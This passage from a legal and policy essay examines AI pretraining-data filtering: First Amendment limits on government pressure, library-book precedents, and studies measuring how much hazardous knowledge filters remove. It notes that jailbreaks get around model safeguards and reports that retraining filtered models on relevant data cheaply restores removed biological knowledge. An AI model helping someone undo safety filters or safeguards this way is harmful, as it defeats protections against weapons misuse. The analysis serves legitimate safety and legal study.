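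In December 2025 guidance, the White House budget office told agencies to put the two principles into their contracts. It also told them to ask vendors for documents such as usage policies and model or data cards, which summarise how a developer built and tested a model. Agencies that want more detail can ask about pretraining and later training.

Neither the order nor the guidance requires a developer to add anything to its training data or remove anything from it, though they could affect the data indirectly. A developer that deliberately filtered out one side of a political argument might be encoding a partisan judgment in its model's outputs. But the order lets vendors satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing such judgments, for example in the model's standing instructions, which are far easier to change than a training corpus. A biosecurity filter is not partisan, so the order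 probably doesn't apply to it.

A government contract that required filtering would raise the question of unconstitutional conditions. Under this doctrine, the government may not use a benefit to make someone give up a right that it could not take away directly. In *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), the Supreme Court let the government bar abortion counselling in family planning projects that it funded, because clinics could still offer counselling in separate projects. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule that groups receiving money to fight HIV must adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because the rule also governed what the groups professed outside the funded work.

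On this reasoning, an agency could buy a model trained without information about nerve agents for its own staff. It could not require a developer to filter all of the developer's models as a condition of a contract, at least if choosing a training corpus is the developer's own speech. But a condition on the government's copy of a model could easily affect other customers' copies. Although a developer can write separate instructions for each customer, it usually trains one base model for all of them, and a second pretraining run would be very expensive.

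The developer would argue that the condition therefore controls what it offers the public, as in the 2013 case. The government would reply that it had set terms only for what it was buying, and that using one base model for everyone was the company's commercial choice. *Rust* partly supports the government, because clinics in that case also had to pay to keep their projects separate. No court appears to have ruled on this for training data. An agency might add that a model it commissioned is government speech, a defence discussed in the next section.

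### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best recent evidence of how judges treat pressure on an AI developer comes from a dispute over the military's use of Anthropic's model, Claude. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept "all lawful uses" or he would either designate it a supply chain risk or invoke a law to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk.

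In *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (August 27, 2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. The court accepted that the department was free to choose another supplier. But the government had also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Officials undermined their security argument by continuing to negotiate with the company after declaring it a risk.

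Anthropic lost its challenge in Washington to a parallel exclusion under a different statute. In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion, finding that the company had not shown that its speech was chilled during the litigation and that its interests seemed "primarily financial" (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). On September 25, two of the panel's three judges upheld the exclusion. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), they found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a security risk.

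Anthropic has asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026) thinks the court will probably grant the request, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

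The California ruling suggests that a developer can prove an improper motive when its evidence includes emails, a deadline and a president's insults on social media. Judging by the Washington ruling, officials may have a better chance of winning if they present their demand as a security decision about what the government buys, and they could easily describe a demand to filter out bioweapons research that way.

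In both courts, however, the claimant was a company that had refused to comply. A developer that gave in would have little reason to sue and might well present the filter as its own idea, and its users would not have the emails to show otherwise.

### What a user would have to prove

A user suing over pressured filtering would need to establish the following:

1. **A filter caused the gap.** The user must identify the model and the missing subject, and rule out a refusal, a run-time block or ordinary ignorance.
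2. **An official coerced or controlled the developer.** The complaint should name the official, the date, the demand and the threat or inducement. A public recommendation would not be enough.
3. **The pressure came first and made the difference.** The user must show that the developer would otherwise have kept the documents.
4. **The user personally lost something.** A researcher who relied on the model for work on that subject could show this more easily than an occasional user.
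5. **A court can provide a remedy.** For an injunction, the pressure must be continuing or likely to recur, and the developer must be likely to restore the documents once it stops. For damages, the defendant would realistically have to be a state official without immunity.
6. **The filtering violated the right to receive information.** The user must persuade the court that leaving text out of a corpus restricts that right, and then overcome the government's justification.

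A claim over filtered weapons research would probably fail at the third step, because developers remove such material for their own reasons. A claim over political material would be stronger there, since fewer companies would remove it unprompted. That claim could still fail at the first step, because users cannot inspect the corpus. Courts accept plausible allegations at the start of a case, but users must have some facts to allege before they can demand a developer's records. In practice, they would need a leaked letter or a developer willing to testify that it had filtered under threat and would restore the documents.

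## Whether leaving documents out is like a library choosing its books

If a public body built the model, a user doesn't have to prove that an official pressured anyone, because the state did the filtering. She still has to show that leaving documents out of the training data restricts her right to receive them. The closest American precedents concern public libraries, which use public money to buy some of what other people write and leave out most of it. Judges have never agreed on what the First Amendment requires of libraries, and readers lost major appeals in 2025 and 2026.

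### Nine books on Long Island

In 1976 the school board of Island Trees, New York, removed nine books from its school libraries, including Kurt Vonnegut's *Slaughterhouse-Five*, and called them "anti-American", among other things. Steven Pico and four other students sued. In *Board of Education v. Pico* (1982), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let the case go to trial, but no opinion on the First Amendment had a majority.

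Justice Brennan thought that a school board may not remove library books because it dislikes their ideas. He based this partly on students' right to receive information. Barthold says four justices supported that right, but only Marshall and Stevens joined Brennan on it. Blackmun agreed with him about the removals but denied that the state had "any affirmative obligation to provide students with information or ideas". White wanted a trial to establish why the board had acted, and he declined to discuss the First Amendment. The other four would have ruled for the board, which later returned the books rather than go to trial.

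Brennan limited his rule to removals from a school library. It didn't cover purchases or classroom teaching, and a board could still remove a book that was "pervasively vulgar" or educationally unsuitable. The test was the board's motive. An agency that kept papers on making viruses more transmissible out of a public model would have a good defense, because it would be worried about what someone might do with the papers rather than objecting to their ideas. An agency that left out criticism of its own record would be much closer to the Island Trees board.

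### A filter that adults could switch off

*United States v. American Library Association* (2003) is a closer match on the surface because it concerned filtering software. Congress had required libraries that took federal money for internet access to install software blocking obscene images, child sexual abuse imagery and, for children, other harmful sexual images. The software also blocked thousands of harmless pages. The Court upheld the law 6–3, again without a majority opinion.

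Chief Justice Rehnquist, writing for four justices, reasoned that libraries need broad discretion to judge what is worth offering. He added that a library may vet some of what it provides online even if it doesn't vet everything. That remark would help a state agency that trains a model on most of the web but removes one subject.

However, the law let librarians switch off the filter for an adult who asked, and the government assured the Court that the adult would not have to explain why. Justices Kennedy and Breyer, whose votes made the majority, both relied on this. Kennedy wrote that if a library could not unblock a site for an adult promptly, the adult might have a new case. Because a run-time block can be switched off on request and a pretraining filter cannot, the decision gives a state better support for blocking a model's answers than for filtering its pretraining data.

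Justice Souter argued in dissent that a library saves money and shelf space when it declines to buy a book, but that paying for internet access and then blocking part of it is closer to buying an encyclopedia and cutting out pages. This is a further problem for the library comparison, because developers also download the whole crawl before they delete the hazardous documents. A user would certainly quote the dissent, though no court has to follow it.

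### Llano County

Judge Duncan's opinion in *Little v. Llano County* (2025) is the most thorough argument that readers cannot challenge a library's choices. The Texas county removed 17 books from its libraries, including *They Called Themselves the K.K.K.*, a sex-education book for pre-teens and *Larry the Farting Leprechaun*. The county's witnesses generally described this as routine weeding, in which librarians discard books that are misleading, ugly, superseded, trivial, irrelevant or available elsewhere. But Duncan accepted that the county commissioners had ordered the removals after complaints from the public.

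Seven library users sued. A trial judge ordered the library to put back all 17 books, and a panel of the Fifth Circuit reduced the number to eight. In May 2025 the full court of 17 judges dismissed the users' free speech claims.

Ten judges held that readers cannot use the right to receive information to challenge a library's decisions. Duncan explained that the earlier cases, from leaflets to prescription prices, stopped the government from coming between a private speaker and a listener, whereas these readers wanted the government itself to supply the books. He thought that a right to challenge removals would logically include a right to challenge a refusal to buy. He also doubted that judges could apply any standard consistently. The two judges in the panel's majority had disagreed about nine of the 17 books, and the readers' lawyer had maintained that a library could not discard a former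 Klan leader's book because of its racism. Finally, anyone who wanted the books could buy them or borrow them elsewhere. (India's forfeiture of 25 books in Kashmir was harsher in this respect.)

Only seven of the ten judges joined the part of the opinion in which Duncan calls a library's collection government speech. In their view, the county's selection conveys the message "These books are worth reading." Duncan compared this to a city choosing which donated monuments to display in its park, and he also relied on *Moody*. This part is not a holding because seven of 17 judges are not a majority, although the Volokh Conspiracy describes the government speech ruling as a 10–7 decision.

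The readers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2025) argued that the ruling would "immunize flagrant viewpoint discrimination". On December 8, 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to SCOTUSblog's *Little v. Llano County*. That refusal sets no precedent, but the ruling still binds federal trial courts in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A Texan who sued over documents left out of a state-built model's training data would probably lose, because she too would be asking the government to supply something.

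The same reasoning would help her challenge a filtering mandate on private developers. Duncan accepted that the government may not stop people from receiving what private speakers offer them. A law that forbids a willing company to train on certain papers is much more like holding back someone's mail than removing books from a public library.

### Iowa, Florida and the military's schools

Iowa's Senate File 496 bars school libraries from holding any book that describes or depicts a sex act. Publishers Weekly's *Appeals Court Delivers a Mixed Decision in Iowa Book Banning Case* (2024) reports that in August 2024 the Eighth Circuit lifted an order blocking parts of the law but rejected the state's argument that placing and removing school library books is government speech. The judges doubted that the public would see the books on the shelves as conveying a government message.

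The challengers won a new order but lost that one too on April 6, 2026. In *Penguin Random House, LLC v. Robbins* (2026), three judges unanimously held that a student was unlikely to succeed with her right-to-receive claim, because she could find the books elsewhere and had no right to choose books at taxpayers' expense. They also held that *Pico* had decided nothing about the First Amendment. The publishers and authors' separate claim to reach their readers failed because the court treated a school library as part of the curriculum, so the state needed only a reasonable educational purpose. That test comes from *Hazelwood* (1988), in which the Supreme Court let a principal cut pages from a student newspaper.

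The Eighth Circuit then declined to rehear the case. In July the publishers filed a narrower complaint to protect nine books, including *1984* and *To Kill a Mockingbird*, according to Penguin Random House (2026). The court also declined to rehear a companion case about other parts of the law (Eighth Circuit's *Order* (2026)).

Readers lost in both circuits, but the Iowa ruling is easier to limit to schools. A state that built an AI tutor for pupils could cite it to defend filtering out sexual content or material about weapons. The ruling would not apply well to a national research model, because its adult users aren't following a curriculum.

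Two Florida trial judges disagreed about the government speech argument. Publishers Weekly's *Tango Plaintiffs Plan an Appeal to the 11th Circuit* reports that one rejected it in August 2025. The next month, the other accepted it in a case about *And Tango Makes Three*, a children's book about two male penguins who raise a chick, according to The Capitolist's *Florida book ban challenge lawsuits reach appellate courts*. Both disputes went to the Eleventh Circuit.

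When the first case was argued on April 22, 2026, Florida told the judges that it could lawfully stock school libraries only with books by Republican authors (Bloomberg Law, *Book Removal Is 'Government Speech,' Florida Tells 11th Circuit*, 2026). Two of the judges hinted that *Hazelwood* might not directly apply (Caulder, *11th Circ. Mulls Whether High Court Ruling Backs Book Ban*, 2026). The case was still pending in late August (Jensen, *The Court Case in Oregon That Could Have Book Censorship Repercussions*, 2026), and no decision appears to have followed.

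In October 2026 a divided panel of the same court ruled that Florida school board members must testify about why they removed particular books. They can still refuse to testify about adopting their general policies, according to Law360's *Florida Board Must Testify In Book Ban Suit, 11th Circ. Says*. Waagmeester (2026) reports in *School board members can be deposed for removing library books* that the court regarded the removals as administrative decisions rather than legislative ones. Such testimony helps when motive matters, but it would be less useful against a pretraining filter. Officials choose a subject and a threshold, and software then applies them to each document, so nobody could testify about why one toxicology paper is missing.

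Students have done better against the Defense Department, which runs schools for military families. A federal judge in Virginia ordered the department to stop removing certain library books and lessons, and later extended the order to protect the students who sued if they transfer to another of the department's schools (Law360, *DOD Book Ban Injunction Will Follow Transferring Students*). The case was before the Fourth Circuit in June 2026 (Authors Guild, *Brief of Amici Curiae E.K. v. DoDEA*, 2026). In Colorado, a school district under orders to restore 19 books dropped its appeal three days before the hearing, so there will be no appellate ruling in that case (Publishers Weekly, *Defendants in Crookshanks v. Elizabeth School District Abandon Appeal*, 2026). A user of a federally built model could cite the Virginia order, but it is only a preliminary ruling by one trial judge.

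### How a corpus compares with a shelf

| Feature | Public library | State-run model | Private developer's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | The public | The public | A company |
| Usual complaint | Staff removed a book | A new corpus omits documents | A new corpus omits documents |
| Limit on size | Shelf space and money | Computing power and money | Computing power and money |
| Who judges | Librarians, or officials above them | Staff set the rules and a classifier applies them | Staff set the rules and a classifier applies them |
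| Can readers see the gap? | Usually, from the catalogue | Rarely | Rarely |
| Can readers get the item elsewhere? | Usually | Usually, on the web | Usually, on the web |

The two kinds of model differ only in the first row, and in American law that difference is decisive. A company that filters voluntarily is like the owner of a private bookshop, so the library cases don't help readers who object to its filter. Barthold compares a model under government control to the purged library in Arthur Koestler's novel *Darkness at Noon*, where old books disappear and new ones arrive with rewritten history.

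Limited resources justify some filters better than others. A developer can't afford to train on every page it has downloaded, so it has to choose among them, much as a librarian chooses books. It removes hazardous documents for safety reasons, and finding them takes extra computing power. A public agency could defend a quality filter by pointing to its budget, but it would need a safety argument to defend a hazard filter.

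The appeal to expert judgement is also weaker than it sounds. Rehnquist described librarians separating good material from bad, yet the Fifth Circuit ruled for Llano County even though elected commissioners had given the order. An agency might say that virologists chose which subjects to filter, which would help if a court asked about motive, but it could not say that a virologist had judged each paper.

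The biggest difference in practice is that chatbot users can't see which documents were left out. The Llano readers could sue because they had tried to borrow the books and failed, whereas a chatbot user has no catalogue to search. She may easily find a missing paper elsewhere, but if she can't follow it on her own, she has still lost the explanation she wanted.

### Whether a state chatbot speaks for the state

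An agency that built its own model could argue that its corpus is government speech, as Llano County's library shelves are in Duncan's view. To decide such claims, courts consider the history of the medium, whether the public would think the government is speaking, and how far the government controls the message. FIRE's *Brief of Amici Curiae in Support of Appellees* (2026) argues that all three factors weigh against treating Florida's school library shelves as government speech, because public libraries have a history of serving an informed public, people don't hear the government in a diverse collection of books, and the state doesn't actively shape the shelves to send a message.

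There is almost no history to support treating a state chatbot's answers as government speech, but public perception supports it more strongly than it does for a library's collection. Duncan conceded that nobody borrowing Tolstoy expects to read the county's opinions. Someone who asks an official health chatbot about a vaccine, however, will probably take the answer as the agency's advice. Zimmerman, a lawyer for the penguin book's authors, told Publishers Weekly that if the government were curating school libraries, it would choose the same collection for each of them. A national agency with a single model has already made the same selection for all its users.

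The argument is much weaker if the agency releases a general-purpose model for universities to adapt. When a chemist uses that model to summarise her own notes, the agency isn't telling anyone anything. The corpus is also an odd way to convey a message because, unlike the monuments in the city's park, it isn't on display for everyone to see.

If the argument succeeded, the agency could train its model on one party's writings, just as Florida says it could stock school libraries with them. Duncan says people who object to government speech can criticise it and vote against the officials responsible. That political check works tolerably well for a library that voters can walk through, but it hardly exists for a corpus they can't inspect, and a court that accepted the argument would be relying on it.

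### When a new model drops what the old one knew

Brennan treated removing a book as worse than not buying it, while Duncan saw no logical difference between the two. The distinction is hard to apply to a training corpus because developers can assemble a new one for each major model, so a court would first have to decide what collection a missing document had been removed from.

It could compare the corpus with the crawl, as Souter's encyclopedia suggests, but then even deleting duplicates would count as a removal.

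The previous model is a better point of comparison. Suppose a national research agency trains a model on a corpus containing 1,000 papers about how viruses spread. A year later, a new director uses a classifier to remove 950 from the next corpus, and the agency shuts down the old model. A user who relied on the old model has lost something she had. If she kept its answers, she can compare them with the new model's, which gives her better evidence than most users of filtered models have. A court could also ask why the director removed the papers, since that was a particular decision made on a particular date.

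Training a new model on filtered data is hard to call a removal if the agency keeps the old model running, or if it released the old model's weights, since anyone with a copy can go on using it. The agency is then like a library that keeps the old edition of a book and buys a new edition with a chapter missing.

Even a clear removal would not help a challenger much in the Fifth Circuit, where readers have no right to challenge a library's decision to remove a book or not to acquire it. It could matter more in Europe, where the reasoning of the Estonian prison case might require an agency to justify withdrawing a subject from a public model.

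### Search results

A search engine, like a developer, works with many pages that other people wrote. In *Zhang v. Baidu* (2014), eight New York writers and video producers who supported democracy in China sued the Chinese search company Baidu for leaving their work out of its results in the United States. They alleged that Baidu was helping the Chinese government censor them. A federal judge in Manhattan dismissed the case. He compared Baidu to a newspaper editor and held that the First Amendment protected its choice of which political ideas to favour. He also noted that a dissatisfied user could easily switch to another search engine.

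If a corpus is like a page of search results, voluntary filtering is protected even when the motive is political, and excluded authors have no claim. But a corpus is more like the search engine's index, the stored collection from which it draws results, because a page missing from the index won't appear however the user phrases the query. The judge in the Baidu case was considering results that people could see. Switching to another model may also help users less than switching search engines, since another developer may have filtered out the same subject. The ruling binds no other court, and Baidu might do worse today if judges follow Justice Barrett's remark about foreign companies.

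### Newspaper archives

*The Times* left two articles linking a businessman to Russian organised crime on its website after he sued over them, and the English courts held it liable for the online copies too. In *Times Newspapers v. United Kingdom* (2009), the European Court of Human Rights said that internet archives are valuable for education and historical research, and that Article 10 protects them. It still found no violation, because the newspaper could have added a notice about the dispute and nobody had required it to delete the articles.

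*Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023) concerned a 1994 report in the newspaper *Le Soir* that named a doctor who had caused a fatal car crash. After the newspaper put its archive online, the Belgian courts ordered the publisher to replace his name with an X. The European Court of Human Rights upheld the order by 12 votes to five. It said archives should generally remain intact, but it gave weight to the years that had passed, the harm to a man who was not a public figure, and the survival of the original in the print archive.

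On this analogy, a state that ordered changes to a corpus would have to prefer a small alteration to a deletion. It might require developers to remove only the dangerous passage from a paper, which is the aim of token-level filtering. A warning label, the remedy in the *Times* case, would be less useful because it cautions human readers, but a model could still learn a nerve agent recipe from a labelled page.

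A training corpus isn't much like an archive, because people don't consult it and developers throw away most of what they collect. In both Strasbourg cases, the publisher wanted to keep its articles unchanged, so neither case helps a user who objects to a developer's choice to filter. The analogy works better for a web crawl. Common Crawl, a nonprofit, publishes free copies of web pages that researchers study and many developers use for training. If a European government ordered an archive of that kind to delete virology papers, the Strasbourg cases would apply almost directly, and developers who relied on the archive would lose the papers even if they filtered nothing themselves.

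## How much information filtering takes away

A court weighing a burden on readers asks how much information they lose and whether they can get it elsewhere. Researchers can answer part of this by training two models that differ only in whether their training data was filtered, then giving both the same tests. In these experiments, filtering removed much of what a model would have learned about the filtered subject, and the tests detected little other damage. Filtering also removed some plainly harmless text.

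### Deep Ignorance

The most detailed evidence comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who built the word list and classifier for hazardous biology described earlier. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They left the data for one model unfiltered. For two others, they used the word list to remove 8.42 percent of documents from the main phase of training, then made up the shortfall so that every model trained on the same amount of text.

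The hazard test consists of harmless questions about background knowledge, such as virology, that biosecurity experts treat as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Each question has four options, so random guessing should score about 25 percent.

| Test (scores in percent) | No filter | Word list, plus classifier in the last phase | Word list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard questions, multiple choice | 43.0 | 34.0 | 35.4 |
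| Hazard questions, each answer scored separately | 36.3 | 26.8 | 24.4 |
| MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 44.9 | 44.8 | 43.2 |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1 | 57.9 | 55.5 |

The filter with a classifier halved the model's lead over guessing on the multiple-choice questions. When the model could not compare the options, its score fell close to chance. General ability barely changed, although filtering with the word list alone lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 points.

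A narrow loss would barely change those averages. A model could lose all its information about hepatitis B and still score almost the same on an exam that also covers law and philosophy. The models were also weak by commercial standards, because the team stopped training once the unfiltered model could answer half of the standard hazard questions.

The team then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the models further on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. Scores rose, but O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. Training on unrelated Wikipedia articles was enough to undo those safeguards, but it taught the filtered models nothing about the missing subject.

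### Anthropic's study and the larger models of 2026

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a smaller effect. Their filter for weapons content lowered a medium-sized model's score on hazardous questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing scores 25 percent. They describe this as a 33 percent reduction because the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8. The model answered about three fewer questions correctly out of every hundred, so a judge who read only the 33 percent figure might greatly overestimate the effect.

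At that setting, the model did not get significantly worse at code, prose, mathematics or general knowledge. Stricter settings mostly hurt its performance in ordinary chemistry and biology, the subjects closest to the material the filter targeted.

One result should make a court cautious about claims of classifier accuracy. The classifier that Chen and colleagues found most accurate on test documents needed too much computing power to run on the whole corpus, so they tried using it to recheck documents that a less demanding classifier had flagged. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. The researchers suspect this happened because real web pages differ too much from their test documents, which an AI had written.

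Two teams have since tested how the effect changes as models grow. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Neil Rathi and Alec Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, removing medical text from the training data as a harmless stand-in for dangerous material. When they removed whole medical documents, their largest model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with one thirtieth of the computing power. Removing only the medical words and phrases, rather than whole documents, lowered that fraction to one seven-thousandth. The filtered models scored near chance on questions from medical licensing and entrance exams, but about as well as unfiltered models on sciences outside biology and medicine.

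Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested models of up to 5 billion parameters after removing virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and an uncommon programming language from the training data. They also found that, as models grew, the gap widened on the missing subjects and stayed small on everything else. They suspect that a small model improves at every subject mainly by learning how language works, which it can do from any text, while a larger one also learns facts found only in the missing documents. If so, users of commercial models, which are larger, would lose more than these experiments measured. No published comparison appears to reach that size.

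Filtering removes much less information, however, when the filter misses many documents. In one test, Roland and colleagues labelled only half the data, and the filter treated the rest as harmless. The filtered model then did as well on the subjects the filter was meant to remove as an ordinary model does after 85 percent of its training. This supports the earlier point that a user has a weak complaint about a single missing paper.

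The same team proposes an alternative to filtering in which a separate module absorbs most of what a model learns about a dangerous subject. The developer can switch that module off for the public and leave it on for approved users. With the module off, the model did about as badly on the subject as a filtered one. The method remains untested in commercial models.

### Virus data, and the price of putting knowledge back

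Developers have also filtered the training data of models that work with biological sequences instead of prose. The makers of ESM3, which models proteins, left a large set of viral proteins out of the data for its open version. The makers of Evo 2, which models DNA, left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms whose cells have nuclei. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which proposes graded controls on such data, cites findings that both models did poorly on tasks involving the missing viruses. Vaccine researchers may need the same abilities that this filtering weakens.

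The exclusions did not remove all the relevant knowledge. In *ViroBench* (2026), the largest Evo 2 model classified viruses about as well as models trained on viral data. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, found that people with access to Evo 2's weights could recover some of the excluded knowledge. Language models can also learn indirectly. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2 learned some French from English pages that contained French phrases.

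*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) compared protein models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters trained with and without viral proteins. Larger models predict the effects of mutations better, but the filtered models got only 36 percent of that improvement on viral proteins, compared with 99 percent on other proteins. Most of the loss was in a single family of viruses, even though the filter had removed all viral proteins.

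Further training on the missing data restored nearly all of the lost performance and cost about $80 even for the largest model. Maiwald and colleagues therefore call filtering "moderately effective" but not durable against someone who has the relevant data and modest computing power. They estimate that one of O'Brien and colleagues' attempts to restore the biology knowledge would cost about $50.

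O'Brien and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that 305 million tokens is not very much, but argue that good data is the main obstacle. The experts who assembled the papers and questions used in *Deep Ignorance* spent more than $200,000, and truly dangerous material would be harder to collect. But a language model may need very little text to recover some abilities. In *DETER* (2026), the largest filtered model matched an unfiltered one at predicting medical papers after about 100,000 tokens of further training, roughly the length of a novel. Predicting papers is a different measure from exam scores, though, and medical papers are easy to find.

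The loss therefore lasts for some people but not for others. Someone who uses a chatbot through a website cannot retrain it, and neither can most people who download an open-weight model. A person with the weights, the filtered documents and some skill may be able to undo the filter in a day. This should concern a court, because the people a safety filter is meant to stop are more likely than ordinary readers to make that effort.

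### Harmless documents in the bin

O'Brien and colleagues examined a small random sample of the documents their milder filter had removed. The sample included a Wikipedia article on a college basketball tournament that COVID-19 cut short, a news report on oil prices, and a programmer's question about protecting code from reverse engineering. It also included some French translation exercises, perhaps because the classifier had learned only from English text. Most of the documents removed in the last phase of training were scientific papers, and those in the sample covered ordinary medical topics such as hepatitis B and Crohn's disease.

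The team concluded that its filters probably have high false-positive rates but did not measure them, because labelling enough documents would have taken a huge amount of work. Chen and colleagues also read samples of what they had removed, and thought their classifier had correctly identified weapons material. Neither team reports what share of the removed documents were harmless, which is the figure a court would most want.

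The strict threshold caused much of the loss. *Deep Ignorance* removed any document that its classifier scored above 0.0105 out of 1. A threshold of 0.5 would have removed 2.02 percent of documents in the last phase instead of 4.96 percent. The team trained and released a model at that setting but left it out of the main tests, so the paper does not show how much protection the extra removals added. A state defending a strict threshold would need that comparison.

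Quality filters discard far more text than hazard filters do, and some of it may be worth keeping. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that large enough models can tolerate junk and learn useful things from very noisy pages. But a quality filter usually leaves other pages on the same subject, while a hazard filter is meant to remove them all.

Filters for offensive language can also remove harmless writing. Google built a corpus called C4 partly by discarding pages that contained words on a list of sexual terms. A 2021 audit by Jesse Dodge and others found that the harmless writing lost this way included work by gay and transgender people and by sex educators.

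In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested the same list and three other filters on sentences from Common Crawl. Among the sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged, the sexual word list flagged 76.8 percent of those that mentioned transgender people and 48.5 percent of those that mentioned people who are not transgender. It flagged 99.3 percent of those that mentioned Central Americans, while two classifiers flagged only 8.1 and 0.4 percent. A list of slurs flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people slightly less often than sentences that mentioned others.

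The comparison shows that the losses depend heavily on which filter a developer chooses, which may help a claimant who argues that a narrower filter was available. Because it leaves out every sentence that passed all four filters, it cannot show how much of the writing about each group the filters remove overall.

Two linguistics students also read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5 percent of the text the filters had flagged. One passage they would have kept described the hostile reception of a Black woman who sang about sex in the early 1970s. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, so the figure is not an error rate for the whole web. The filters also missed a good deal of hate speech and private information, so a developer could lose harmless text and still fail to remove the text it meant to filter out.

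These mistakes support different legal complaints. An over-broad biology filter mostly harms scientists and their readers, and the dispute is about whether safety required it. When a filter removes writing about transgender people, the dispute is about why they in particular should be harmed, even if nobody intended it.

### Filtering as a censor's tool

Ball and Hackemann argue that better safety filters are also better tools for censors. Censors can use word lists to remove named people or events and classifiers to remove viewpoints, and improved language models make such classifiers easier to build. Ball and Hackemann think the cost would limit this misuse of pretraining filters to well-resourced actors.

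Their definition of misuse covers filtering that violates internationally recognised human rights, including access to information, and filtering that serves a few powerful people at the expense of users who cannot see or challenge it. The second part could cover a company that voluntarily filters data to promote its owner's politics, but probably not a biosecurity filter.

Much of their evidence comes from China. The 2023 rules on AI output require "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity or social stability, or harms the nation's image. Regulators reportedly make each company prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model's answers are safe, and another 5,000 to 10,000 that the model must refuse. About half of the questions it must refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. In 2023 the authorities also blocked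 Hugging Face, an American site where developers share models and datasets.

We can learn little about a Chinese chatbot's training data from its silence about Tiananmen Square, because so many controls work at once. Models built elsewhere are better evidence. Ball and Hackemann cite three studies published between 2024 and 2026 as showing that Western models give censored answers when users write in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. They attribute this to the Chinese government's influence over the text available in that script, but do not say how large the effect is.

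The Western developers could have produced this result without filtering anything or intending it, because the state had removed the text before they collected it. A user who gets a censored answer in Chinese therefore has no obvious legal claim against the developer. The example also complicates the case against filters, because removing propaganda might make a corpus more balanced, as TildeOpen's makers hoped.

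Ball and Hackemann discuss critics who would stop research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. These critics think adults should decide for themselves what to read, and point out that nobody expects Microsoft to check every document people write in Word. They may welcome jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safeguards, as insurance against censorship. Pretraining filters weaken that insurance, because no prompt can draw out information the model never learned. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping alignment research because they think unsafe models can help criminals and terrorists, and they cite reported suicides linked to chatbots.

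Other critics consider the warning exaggerated. They argue that a government determined to censor AI can ban foreign models, and that courts in democracies can protect free expression. Ball and Hackemann reply that such protection requires a strong rule of law and officials who can verify what companies have done. In the United States, they expect the Constitution to stop most government censorship of models, but think it may protect a company that manipulates its own models. They recommend independent audits, public tests for missing information and competition among many models.

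The argument shows that a censor could use a safety filter's methods, but not that filtering out virology papers leads to filtering out political criticism. A court could reasonably ask who chose the filtered subjects and whether anyone can inspect the list, without treating every filter as a first step towards Chinese-style censorship.

### What a user can still find out

O'Brien and colleagues tested how well filtered models can use a document in their prompt. They asked 1,000 questions drawn from the summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than guessing. With the right summary, they did nearly as well as the unfiltered model.

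Users of a chatbot that can search the web may therefore lose access to much less information than was filtered from its training data. However, the experiment gave each model exactly the right passage, and a real search may find the wrong page or nothing. If search restores what the filter removed, the state can argue that the burden on users is light, but it would also have to concede that the filter does less to keep the information from someone dangerous.

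Users can look for a missing subject only if they realise it is missing. Some of Rathi and Radford's filtered models answered medical questions with obvious nonsense. Others wrote fluent but false sentences, including one that named cancer and heart disease as possible causes of dry lips. A reader could easily mistake that for ordinary medical advice and never look for a better source.

Developers could train a model to decline questions about the subject they filtered out, but how well this works depends on how they filtered. A model trained on data with medical words removed learned to decline medical questions and still answered others. A model trained on data with whole medical documents removed declined ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones. O'Brien's and Anthropic's teams both removed whole documents.

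Developers' own reports are usually vague about safety filtering, so users can learn little from them. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that none of the leading companies that mentioned safety filtering gave precise details of how much they had removed or how they had tested the results.

On this evidence, a court would probably find the burden light for someone who can search for a paper and read it. The burden is heavier for someone who relies on the model to explain a subject and gets a confident, wrong answer, and she is also the least likely to know that information is missing.

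## Whether a law requiring safety filtering could survive in court

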